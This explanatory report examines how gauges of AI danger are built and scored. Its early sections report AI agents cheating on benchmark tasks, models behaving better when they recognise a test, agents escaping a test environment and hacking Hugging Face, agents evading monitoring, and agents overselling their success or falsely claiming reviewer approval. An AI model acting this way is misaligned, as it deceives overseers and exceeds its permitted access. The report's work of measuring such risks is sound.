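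Gray Swan's results for 20 models range from cheating in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports. With a spread this wide, a gauge could look reassuring or alarming depending on whether its publisher used the best model, the worst or the most popular.

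Cheating on ordinary tasks may be a sign of catastrophic risk. Cawley (2026) argues for a link in the title of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA mentions two pieces of evidence. In an Anthropic study from August 2026, models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour. A month earlier, a group of OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Both make the link plausible, but neither shows how much more dangerous a model is if it cheats in 8% of runs instead of 4%.

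Models that recognise tests make these measures less reliable, because they may behave well only when they think they are being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a falling cheating rate could mean that newer models behave better or that they are better at spotting tests.

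The rate also depends on the choice of scenarios. On a benchmark that peralice's group is developing, Opus 5.5 cheats roughly 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 roughly 10%, although the two have the same rate in Gray Swan's test.

The same runs can produce very different cheating rates, depending on the denominator. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of passes. The models passed 41.5% of their attempts, but only 26.1% without cheating, so passes with cheating made up 15.4% of all attempts. The task's wording also affects the rate. When Kouremetis added the strictest instructions against cheating, the overall rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

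Investigators can count only the cheating they detect. The US standards agency NIST warns that its figures show what its current tool detects and are not absolute claims about any model. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. A better detector would raise the measured rate even if no model had changed, so a gauge's publisher should test the old and new detectors on the same runs before switching.

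Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they don't end up in training data. This makes it harder for developers to prepare their models for the test, but outsiders who want to check a result have to write their own scenarios.

### Counting incidents

Incident counts start from harm that people have already noticed. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, collects reports that anyone can submit, mostly news articles. Editors decide whether each report describes harm or near-harm involving an AI system, and they group reports about the same event. The OECD's monitor relies more on software. It scans the news for articles about harm from AI or events that could have led to harm, and groups them into incidents and hazards.

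Both depend heavily on what journalists cover. A chatbot that embarrasses a famous company may lead to dozens of articles, while a wrongly refused benefits claim may lead to none. The AI Incident Database also depends on how much time its editors have. Because people can submit old events, the count for a past year can still rise.

A newer collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, gathers complaints about AI agents directly from places where programmers talk to one another, such as GitHub and Hacker News, instead of relying on journalists. It uses a language model to sort them and has published 3,607 reports, none of them verified. About 41% involved no real damage, and 3.4%, or 121 reports, involved irreversible or critical harm. An input based on the total would mostly reflect annoyances, and neither the total nor the count of severe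 cases would reveal much about people who never post on such sites.

Suppose a database records 300 incidents one year and 450 the next, while use of AI doubles from one billion sessions to two billion. The count has risen by half, but the rate has fallen by a quarter, from 300 to 225 incidents per billion sessions. Someone deciding whether to use AI would want the rate. For a gauge of the danger to society as a whole, the count may be more relevant, because people suffer more harm in total even though each session has become safer.

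Neither figure allows for changes in reporting. The number of recorded incidents equals use times the true incident rate times the share of incidents that people report. If that share is 10% in the first year, the 300 records represent 3,000 incidents. Suppose it rises to 15% in the second year because AI is in the news more. The 450 records also represent 3,000 incidents, and the true rate has halved. If the share instead drops to 5% because editors cannot keep up, the 450 records represent 9,000 incidents, and the true rate has risen by half.

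Researchers can avoid much of this problem by sampling real use instead of counting complaints. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes how the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% of the sessions (around 170) contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent overselling its success. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. The sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own traffic, so the rates may differ elsewhere. Even so, repeating the study regularly on similar samples would give a gauge a better input than a count of complaints, because the result would not depend on who chose to report a problem.

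### Judging regulation and counting news

IMD's clock also uses judgements of regulation, and its team monitors thousands of news feeds. These inputs are much harder to connect with harm. A law can reduce risk if it changes what companies do, but someone who moves a gauge when the law passes is judging its text before it has had any effect. Governments also often regulate after accidents, so stricter rules may appear when the danger is growing.

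To show that AI laws reduce harm, researchers would have to compare harm before and after a law took effect, or between places with different laws. Murray and colleagues note that there is little data on actual harm directly linked to AI, which makes such comparisons difficult for now. Until there is more data, a gauge could use something more specific than a general impression of regulation, such as the share of new models that independent testers examined before release. Outsiders could check that figure, and such testing might catch problems before they cause harm.

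The volume of news is easy to count but a poor guide to harm. In 2018, students at the University of California, San Diego compared causes of death in the United States with newspaper coverage of them. Terrorism accounted for about a third of that coverage in the New York Times and the Guardian, but for fewer than one death in 10,000. In AI, a product launch or a quarrel between executives can produce more articles than an injury, and companies can add to the total with press releases. News can help a gauge's publisher find events to investigate, but the number of articles should not affect its reading.

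### Goodhart's law

An input that works well can fail once people have a reason to change it. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships in monetary policy tended to break down when central banks tried to use them for control. Goodhart's law now usually refers to the more general claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

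The World Bank's Doing Business index is a well-documented example. From 2003 the Bank compared countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a business, eventually ranking 190 economies. Governments began trying to improve their rank. India, for instance, aimed for the top 50. The Bank based India's score on Mumbai and Delhi, so reforms in those two cities could improve the country's rank even if businesses elsewhere noticed no change.

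Some of the manipulation happened inside the Bank. WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from the Bank's leadership. The changes lifted China from 85th place to 78th. The Bank stopped publishing the index the same month.

Perplexity would become a target in the same way if AI companies had to stay below a limit, because they would then have a reason to make their loss look worse than it is. They have little reason to do so now. Kaplan proposes placing outside auditors inside AI companies to verify figures for models that the public cannot use. The World Bank's experience suggests that someone independent should also check the gauge's publisher, because in China's case the publisher's own staff changed the data.

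## Combining the inputs into one figure

A publisher with good inputs still has to combine them into one figure, using either a composite index or a causal risk model. A causal risk model follows one kind of harm from start to finish and estimates how often it happens and how much damage it does. The result is a probability or an amount of damage per year. An index takes much less work to produce, but its points have no unit.

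Most indices of AI danger fit Martin Ravallion's description of a mashup index in *Mashup Indices of Development* (2011). Their makers can choose almost any components and weights, because neither theory nor established practice guides the choice. Gross domestic product also combines very different things, such as cars and haircuts, but economists have reasons for using market prices as the weights. There is no comparable basis for weighting a score on a hazardous biology test against a cheating rate.

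### Rescaling

Inputs come in different units, so the publisher first has to make them comparable. A common method, min-max rescaling, sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1:

rescaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

In Gray Swan's tracker, cheating rates run from 0.8% to 62.8%. On a 0-to-1 scale between those extremes, Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% becomes 7.2/62, or 0.12. If the worst model had cheated in only 20% of runs, Neon's 8.0% would become 0.38. The OECD and European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that extreme values can become unintended benchmarks in this way.

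Ranking the models avoids the problem but discards their absolute levels of danger. If every model became twice as dangerous, the ranks would stay the same. To track danger over time, it is better to measure each input against fixed reference points published in advance.

If an input grows by doubling, the publisher must also decide whether to take its logarithm before rescaling it. Suppose an input rises from 1 to 16 in four yearly doublings. After two years it is 4, which min-max rescaling converts to 0.2, or to 0.5 if the publisher takes logarithms first. The danger seems to surge at the end on the plain scale but climb steadily on the logarithmic one. To tell which scale is right, the publisher has to know how the input leads to harm.

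### Weights and trade-offs

The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements", whichever method produces them. Experts can divide a fixed number of points among the inputs, although this becomes difficult with more than about a dozen. Statistical methods can derive weights from the correlations between inputs, but an input that is correlated with the others is not necessarily important. Giving more weight to the most reliable data favours inputs that are easy to measure.

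Many publishers give every input the same weight, which is still a judgement about how much each one matters. If an index averages five tests of hacking ability and one of biological knowledge, hacking counts for five-sixths of the score.

Weights also set the trade-offs between inputs. In an average of two equally weighted inputs, a fall of 0.1 in one cancels a rise of 0.1 in the other. Ravallion's main complaint is that publishers rarely work out these trade-offs in the inputs' original units, which would let readers judge them. His best-known example is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. The old version added the three, so the trade-offs between them were constant. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, notes that even Francisco Rodriguez, a defender of the index, considered this a defect.

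The version of the Human Development Index introduced in 2010 multiplies its components. Under this formula, Ravallion calculated, the national income per person needed to make up for one year of life expectancy was almost $9,000 in the richest countries and about 50 cents in Zimbabwe. Zimbabwe's income was so low that its life expectancy would have had to exceed 150 years to match the score of the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of Congo.

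Members of the UN team objected that the index is not a complete measure of welfare, so nobody should interpret its trade-offs as the value of anything. Ravallion replied that the trade-offs are still the values the index attaches to one component relative to another, and that readers need them to judge whether it measures human development well. His reply seems right, and it applies equally to an AI index whose publisher calls it only a signal.

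### Adding or multiplying

A way of combining scores that looks perverse in a measure of human welfare can be correct in a measure of danger. Suppose a gauge scores AI's capability, autonomy and access to the physical world from 0 to 1. The scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 in year A, and all three are 0.6 in year B. The arithmetic mean (the sum divided by three) is 0.63 in year A and 0.60 in year B, while the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) is 0.43 in year A and 0.60 in year B.

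| Rule | Year A | Year B | Riskier year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.63 | 0.60 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.60 | B |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.22 | B |
| Chance that at least one condition holds | 0.99 | 0.94 | A |

If harm requires all three conditions, multiplication is the right rule, because high capability cannot make up for a lack of access. If the scores are also independent probabilities, their product is the probability that all three conditions hold, and year B is 2.7 times as risky as year A. The geometric mean puts the years in the same order but shrinks the gap between them. If any one condition were enough for harm, the last row would apply. The arithmetic mean suits harms to which each input contributes separately.

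If AI is a limited risk until it can carry out its plans, as IMD holds, the inputs should be multiplied. But the product depends on where each scale's zero is set. Min-max rescaling would give the year with the lowest access score a 0 for access and therefore a 0 overall, however high its other scores were.

The rule also depends on a correct causal model. Suppose an AI system without physical access has a 0.5 probability of being able to pay or persuade people to act for it. The third condition then holds if the system has either access or helpers, and the probability of this is 0.55 in year A and 0.80 in year B. The products become 0.45 and 0.29, so year A is again the riskier one.

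### Sensitivity analysis and correlated inputs

A publisher can find out how much such choices matter with an uncertainty analysis, varying all the doubtful choices together to see how far the result can move. A sensitivity analysis then shows which choice causes most of the movement.

In the example, let access have a weight of w while capability and autonomy share the rest equally. The weighted arithmetic mean is 0.9 − 0.8w in year A and 0.6 in year B, so year A scores as riskier when w is below 37.5%. With a weighted geometric mean, year A scores as riskier only when w is below about 18%. Between those two values, which include equal weights of 33%, the order of the years depends on which mean the publisher uses.

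Individual rankings can change a lot even when two versions of an index with different weights correlate closely, so the high correlations that publishers often cite to defend their weights are weak reassurance. The World Bank reported correlations of 0.997 and 0.982 between its Doing Business rankings and two alternatives, yet according to Ravallion one country moved from about 50th to 80th. Changes over time can also depend on the weights. *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness* reports that more than two-thirds of countries' improvements on the Human Development Index between 1980 and 2013 were not robust. A publisher who announces that AI has become more dangerous since last year should therefore check whether the figure also rises under other reasonable weights.

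Correlated inputs can also distort the weights. If an index averages a coding test, a mathematics test and a cheating rate, and the two tests always rise together, general capability gets two-thirds of the weight. Dropping one of the tests isn't always the right fix, because correlation alone doesn't show whether two inputs measure the same thing. The OECD handbook gives the example of two measures of business readiness, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website, which had a correlation of 0.88. They might measure the same thing or two different steps in adopting technology.

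Correlation among the inputs can make an index look more robust than it is. If every input rises, the index rises under any set of positive weights, even if the inputs have little to do with danger.

### SaferAI's cyber risk models

A causal model replaces most of these arbitrary weights with quantities that someone could in principle measure. The research organisation SaferAI has built nine such models of cyberattacks, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Murray and colleagues describe the general method in six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it.

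1. The team chooses scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Its example lists allow 560 combinations, so it keeps a small set of plausible and representative ones.
2. It breaks each scenario into the number of attackers, the attacks each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. The probability of success is a product over stages, such as getting into a network and encrypting its files.
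3. It estimates the baseline risk, meaning the risk with little or no use of AI, from past attacks and security firms' data.
4. It selects key risk indicators, which are measurements of AI that bear on these factors. The cyber models use two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.
5. Experts estimate AI's added effect. They imagine that a given benchmark task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably do, then estimate each factor for attackers who have that system. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. After a discussion they revise their answers.
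6. A Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies them. Many thousands of repetitions produce a distribution of possible totals.

One scenario concerns ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. The team assumed ten criminal groups, each making 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attack and about $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying these gives a baseline of about $102 million a year (10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million). As a check, the team extended the ransom part of this figure to all such criminals and got roughly $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in ransoms worldwide for 2024.

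The fifth step takes the most work. Each expert had to make 50 separate estimates for this scenario alone. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, it had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), covered only the chance of successfully developing and deploying malware. Its experts' answers suggested that the models of early 2025 might raise this chance by 5–10%.

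### What the models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, attackers with the best AI of October 2025 caused more expected damage than attackers without AI. Total expected damage was higher still for a hypothetical AI system that could do every task in the two benchmarks. None of the four factors was the main cause across all scenarios.

Expected damage fell in the other two, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder these attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which cut off the long upper tail and lowered the average. Part of the fall may therefore come from how the AI model answered rather than from anything about attackers.

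The ranges were very wide. For ransomware against smaller firms, the simulated experts' estimates gave these totals:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Able to do every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The most likely value nearly doubles from the first row to the second, but the top of the first row's range is about 200 times the bottom. Publishing only the two most likely values would make a very uncertain change look like a measured one.

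The nine human experts expected AI to add much more to the damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. The two groups gave similar probabilities, within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. SaferAI calls the results illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. It argues that publishing the numbers lets critics say which factor they think is wrong and by how much, which they cannot do with a label such as "high risk".

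### Bayesian networks

Multiplying the average success rates for each stage of an attack gives the wrong overall rate when success at every stage depends on a shared factor, such as the attacker's skill. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of three stages 90% of the time, while the other half pass each stage 10% of the time. The average chance of passing each stage is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 0.5³, or 12.5%. The true success rate is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, or 36.5%.

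A Bayesian network can represent such links. Each variable is a node, an arrow runs from each influence to what it affects, and every node has a table of its probabilities for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. SaferAI's models are simple networks of this kind. They account for some dependence, since experts estimate each stage assuming that the previous one succeeded. But they leave out other links. For example, more criminals would probably join in if attacks succeeded more often.

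Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose fuller networks that analysts would keep updating. One advantage is that analysts can also reason backwards along the arrows, from an outcome to its likely causes. Suppose 20% of attackers use an advanced AI system, and break-ins succeed 30% of the time with it and 5% without it. The overall success rate is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06 + 0.04, or 10%. If investigators then find a successful break-in, the chance that the attacker used the AI system rises from 20% to 0.06/0.10, or 60%. Analysts can use SaferAI's simplified networks to calculate the total risk, but not to answer every question of this kind.

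Networks can also combine opinion with data. An analyst can treat an expert's estimate of 30% as if it came from ten earlier attempts, three of them successful. If 20 real attempts then produce two successes, the new estimate is 5/30, or about 17%. Jackson and colleagues suggest weighting experts by their confidence in their own estimates. This is risky because, in SaferAI's study, some experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's, as one would hope, but others hardly did.

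The number of probabilities required grows quickly as a network becomes more detailed. A node with ten yes-or-no influences needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, unless the analyst simplifies. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists both the number of probabilities and the computing time as obstacles to large networks. Analysts also have to update the network's structure because attackers change their methods. For a gauge of AI risk, a small network about one well-defined harm is therefore more realistic than a large one meant to cover everything.

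### Scenarios the total leaves out

Adding up the modelled scenarios leaves out the risk from scenarios nobody modelled. Suppose the modelled scenarios have a combined 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and the unmodelled ones have an independent 5% chance. The total risk is then 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%. If the 2% is correct, it is a lower bound on the total, because additional scenarios can only raise the chance of a catastrophe.

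Analysts can add a "leak" term to a Bayesian network for causes they have not modelled. SaferAI acknowledged that its models do not include every path to success but set this term to zero for simplicity. It also chose mostly familiar kinds of attack because it thought entirely new ones would probably be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. All nine scenarios have human attackers, so they don't cover cases like the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

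It is less clear whether SaferAI's total is a lower bound in practice, because other simplifications push it up. SaferAI's models assume that attackers can use AI that has no working safeguards, and don't account for defenders improving their methods. But SaferAI thinks its treatment of rare, extremely costly attacks probably makes the total too low. A publisher should state which scenarios the figure covers and keep that list fixed when comparing years, because adding a tenth scenario can raise the figure even if the risk hasn't changed.

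### Monte Carlo simulation and CORTEX

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) presents a scoring framework for AI systems that sorts failures into 29 groups, using more than 1,200 recorded incidents. Each score starts from likelihood times impact, with extra weight for severe cases. It is then adjusted for context, governance, technical exposure, the place of deployment and any risk left after safeguards. The last layer uses Bayesian aggregation and Monte Carlo simulation to show how far the score could vary. This simulated range is different from the margin of error in an experiment, though it can look like one.

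Muhammad and colleagues argue that scores without such tools give "a misleading sense of stability". This is a fair criticism of a bare number, but a simulation can give a misleading sense of accuracy. Suppose an analyst multiplies a likelihood of 0.6 by an impact of 0.5 and assumes each has a standard deviation of 5% of its value. The simulated products will average 0.30, and 95% of them will fall between about 0.26 and 0.34. If the true likelihood is 0.06, the correct product is 0.03, far outside that range.

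Running the simulation 10,000 times instead of 100 makes its average ten times as precise, but the average is still 0.30. The width of the range also comes from the analyst's assumptions. Assuming a standard deviation of 20% instead of 5% would make the range about four times as wide, without any new information about the AI system.

SaferAI's comparison of simulated and human experts shows the same problem with real estimates. The simulated experts disagreed less among themselves than the human ones did. Their narrower spread could reflect genuine agreement, but SaferAI points out that the five simulated experts may have been too similar, so it is no reason to trust them more.

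The spread still helps identify which assumptions matter. If halving the uncertainty about one factor would greatly narrow the spread of the total, that factor is a good candidate for the next study. In SaferAI's models, all four factors contributed to the uncertainty to a similar degree, so better data on just one of them would not narrow the spread greatly.

### One number or several

According to the OECD handbook, supporters of composite figures believe that a single number can capture something real and gets the attention of journalists and politicians. Opponents would stop after choosing a good set of indicators, because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary. Ravallion leans towards the opponents' view and doubts that mashup indices add much to a "dashboard" of separate figures.

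The handbook's example shows how a total can hide differences between its components. On an index of technological achievement, Finland scored 74 and Japan 70, but Finland scored 19 for patents to Japan's 100, and 86 for internet use to Japan's 21. A government that saw only the totals would conclude that the two countries had much the same needs. Similarly, someone deciding what to protect needs to know that lack of physical access was the main thing holding the danger back in year A, and can't learn that from a score of 0.63.

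One weakness of a dashboard is that its figures will sometimes conflict. If capability rises and cheating falls, a minister who wants to know whether the danger has grown still has to weigh one against the other. The minister will probably do this privately and inconsistently, whereas others can criticise the weights in a published index. Some decisions also require a total. A company deciding whether to release a model has to compare all of the expected harm with the benefits, which it cannot do with a list of scores in different units.

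A single number is therefore much easier to justify when it has a unit. Expected damages from separate scenarios can be added in dollars, and probabilities of the same event can be combined by known rules. Scores for biological knowledge, cheating and regulation have no common unit, so publishing them separately is better. A publisher that wants a headline figure can print the components beside it, along with the range of readings that other reasonable weights would give. IMD could do this with very little work, since its team already assesses sophistication, autonomy and execution separately before it sets the clock.

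## Scoring readings against what happened

Once a reading has a defined outcome and a horizon, anyone can compare it with what happened. The standard tools do this for a whole series of forecasts. For example, Anna, Ben and Carla each forecast the chance of rain on 100 days, of which 20 were wet and 80 dry. Anna always says 20%. Ben says 90% before wet days and 60% before dry ones. Carla says 80% on 20 days, 16 of them wet, and 5% on the rest, four of them wet.

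### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots how often the event happened against the stated probability, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Carla's two points, at 5% and 80%, lie on it. When Ben said 60%, the event never happened, and when he said 90%, it always happened, so both of those points lie well off the diagonal.

Most forecasters use many different percentages, so an analyst has to group similar ones before counting outcomes. The choice of groups can change the result considerably. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, quote a warning that this choice lets analysts "fudge results", on purpose or not. They instead use an algorithm that merges neighbouring forecasts until the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises. They also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated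 forecaster's points would stray by chance. The band is wide when there are few forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 30% ten times, there is about a 96% chance that between one and six of the events will happen.

### The Brier score

The Brier score reduces a series of forecasts to one number:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. Carla's score is (16 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8² + 4 × 0.95² + 76 × 0.05²)/100, or 0.07. Anna gets 0.16 and Ben gets 0.29.

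Squaring the gaps gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes the probability is q but announces p expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last part doesn't depend on what the forecaster announces, and the first is smallest when p = q. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The plain gap between p and y is not proper, because someone who believes the chance is 10% would expect an average gap of 0.18 after saying 10%, but only 0.10 after saying 0%.

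Even serious researchers can use improper scores for years. Seismologists have ranked earthquake models with a score based on gambling, in which the models win points from one another. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, proved that this score is proper only when two forecasts compete. With three or more, a forecast that departs from the average can score better than the true probability.

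The Brier score also splits into three parts, which help to explain why a forecaster did well or badly. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the split from the same identity. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability p into one group. Let w be the group's share of all forecasts, q the frequency of events in the group, and b the base rate, meaning the frequency of events overall. Each group's average score is then (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The weighted average of q(1 − q) across the groups equals b(1 − b) minus the spread of the groups' frequencies around b, so

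Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − b)² + b(1 − b)

| Forecaster | Miscalibration, Σ w(p − q)² | Resolution, Σ w(q − b)² | Base-rate uncertainty, b(1 − b) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Carla | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Resolution measures discrimination, and it improves the score because it is subtracted. Base-rate uncertainty is the same for everyone who forecasts the same events, and it equals the score of someone who, like Anna, always announces the base rate. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a useful forecast should beat that benchmark, which requires more resolution than miscalibration.

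Ben fails this test, but his forecasts would be easy to correct. If he said 100% instead of 90% and 0% instead of 60%, his score would fall to 0. Replacing Anna's percentages with different ones would not help her, and she could improve only by learning something about tomorrow's weather.

### The logarithmic score

The other common proper score depends only on the probability given to what happened. It is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, averaged over all forecasts, and lower is again better. A forecast that gave 50% to what happened scores 0.69, one that gave 1% scores 4.6, and one that gave 0% scores infinity.

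Dimitriadis and colleagues found such a case among forecasts of solar flares for 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a slightly better Brier score (0.184) than a model from Trinity College Dublin (0.193). On the logarithmic score, Trinity's model got 0.587, while the Korean agency's score was infinite because it had given zero probability to something that then happened. The infinite score hides the fact that the Korean forecasts were much better calibrated, with a miscalibration of 0.007 against Trinity's 0.034.

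### One disaster in 100 years

The choice between the two scores matters most for rare events. Suppose a disaster happens in one year out of 100, and five forecasters each repeat the same probability every year:

| Probability stated every year | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 | infinite |
| One in a million | 0.0100 | 0.138 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 2% | 0.0100 | 0.059 |
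| 10% | 0.0180 | 0.127 |

If a disaster happens in one of 100 cases, a forecast of 1% for every case has a Brier score of (0.99² + 99 × 0.01²)/100 = 0.0099, where lower is better. A forecast of 0% scores 1/100 = 0.01, and 10% scores (0.81 + 0.99)/100 = 0.018. Calling the disaster impossible therefore scores almost as well as giving the exact rate, and much better than forecasting 10%. Serafini and colleagues show that, in general, if the true probability is below one half, 0% beats every forecast more than twice as high as the truth. On the logarithmic score, even a forecast of one in a million does worse than 10%.

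*The problem with the Brier score* gives a similar example, in which the true rate is 10% and a forecast of 0% scores better than one of 25% (0.100 against 0.1125). It concludes that the Brier score "cannot be trusted" to choose the better of two forecasts. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, objected to the logarithmic score for the opposite reason, that it treats small differences between small probabilities as very serious and a mistaken 0% as "an unforgivable sin".

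The disagreement is about which decisions the forecast will serve. A precaution that costs a thousandth of the loss it would prevent is worth taking once the risk exceeds 0.1%, while one that costs half the loss is worth taking only above 50%. Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that every proper score is a weighted mixture of scores for people who act at different thresholds. The Brier score gives all thresholds from 0% to 100% equal weight, so only a hundredth of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%. The logarithmic score puts far more weight near 0% and 100%. It is the better choice for catastrophes, where the decision is often whether to take a cheap precaution at a low probability, provided the publisher never states 0% unless the event is impossible.

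Neither score helps much before the disaster happens. Over 99 quiet years, a forecaster who says 0% every year gets a perfect score on both. If people score only the year of the disaster, the results favor forecasters who overestimated the risk. For that year, a forecaster who said 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81, which is better than the 0.98 for one who correctly said 1%.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show how strong this second bias can be. In a simulation of 10,000 cases, the best possible forecast had an average squared error of 0.67, compared with 6.96 for a deliberately exaggerated one. On the most extreme 5% of outcomes alone, the exaggerated forecast had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12. They mention the Italian scientists who were convicted of manslaughter in 2012 for not warning of the L'Aquila earthquake and acquitted by a higher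 court three years later.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that grouping forecasts by outcome distorts the evaluation, even if the analyst keeps both groups. Grouping them by stated probability, as in a reliability diagram, avoids this. For a risk gauge, the practical lesson is to score every reading, including the unremarkable ones, and to announce the scoring rule before the first reading.

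### ROC curves for clocks and indices

A clock or an index doesn't give a probability, so it can't have a Brier or logarithmic score. But analysts can still test its discrimination with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. They pick a threshold and treat every reading above it as an alarm. The hit rate is the share of events that came after an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of quiet periods that did. The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold is lowered. With a threshold between 5% and 80%, Carla has a hit rate of 16/20 (80%) and a false alarm rate of 4/80 (5%).

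The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen event had a higher reading than a randomly chosen quiet period, counting ties as half. There are 1,600 ways to pair a wet day with a dry day. Carla's forecast was higher for the wet day in 1,216 of these pairs and tied in 368, so her AUC is (1,216 + 184)/1,600, or 0.875. Ben's AUC is 1, and Anna's is 0.5, the same as guessing.

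The AUC depends only on the order of the readings, so it can score IMD's clock even if a minute doesn't always represent the same amount of risk. But the clock's hand has only ever moved forward, so replacing each reading with its date would give the same AUC.

An AUC can also be high by luck when there are few events. Suppose a gauge reads 20% in five years of a century, including the year of the only disaster, and 0% in the other 95. Its AUC is 0.98 and its Brier score falls to 0.0080. But someone who picked five years at random would include the disaster year 5% of the time.

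### How many years a test needs

How long would people have to wait for a fair test? If a catastrophe has a constant 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of n quiet years in a row is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event, n has to be large enough for this to fall to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 2.996 / 0.01005 ≈ 298.1

If the risk of catastrophe were a constant 1% a year, it would take 299 full years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 0.1% a year it would take about 3,000. The same calculation can set an upper limit on the risk when no catastrophe has happened. In the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI has caused no catastrophe on the scale that the gauges cover. If the yearly risk had been constant, those four years would rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above 53% a year, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05.

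Seeing one event is also far from enough to measure its rate. Suppose someone wants to tell a yearly risk of 1% from one of 2%, and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly announcing the higher risk and a 20% chance of missing it. (Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power.) The usual approximation for the number of independent years is

n = ((1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) / (0.02 − 0.01))²

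= ((0.1637 + 0.1179) / 0.01)² ≈ 793

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The expected number of disasters in 800 years is eight at the lower risk and 16 at the higher, and the dividing line falls between 12 and 13. The normal approximation slightly underestimates the time needed when counts are this small, and an exact calculation gives roughly 850 to 900 years.

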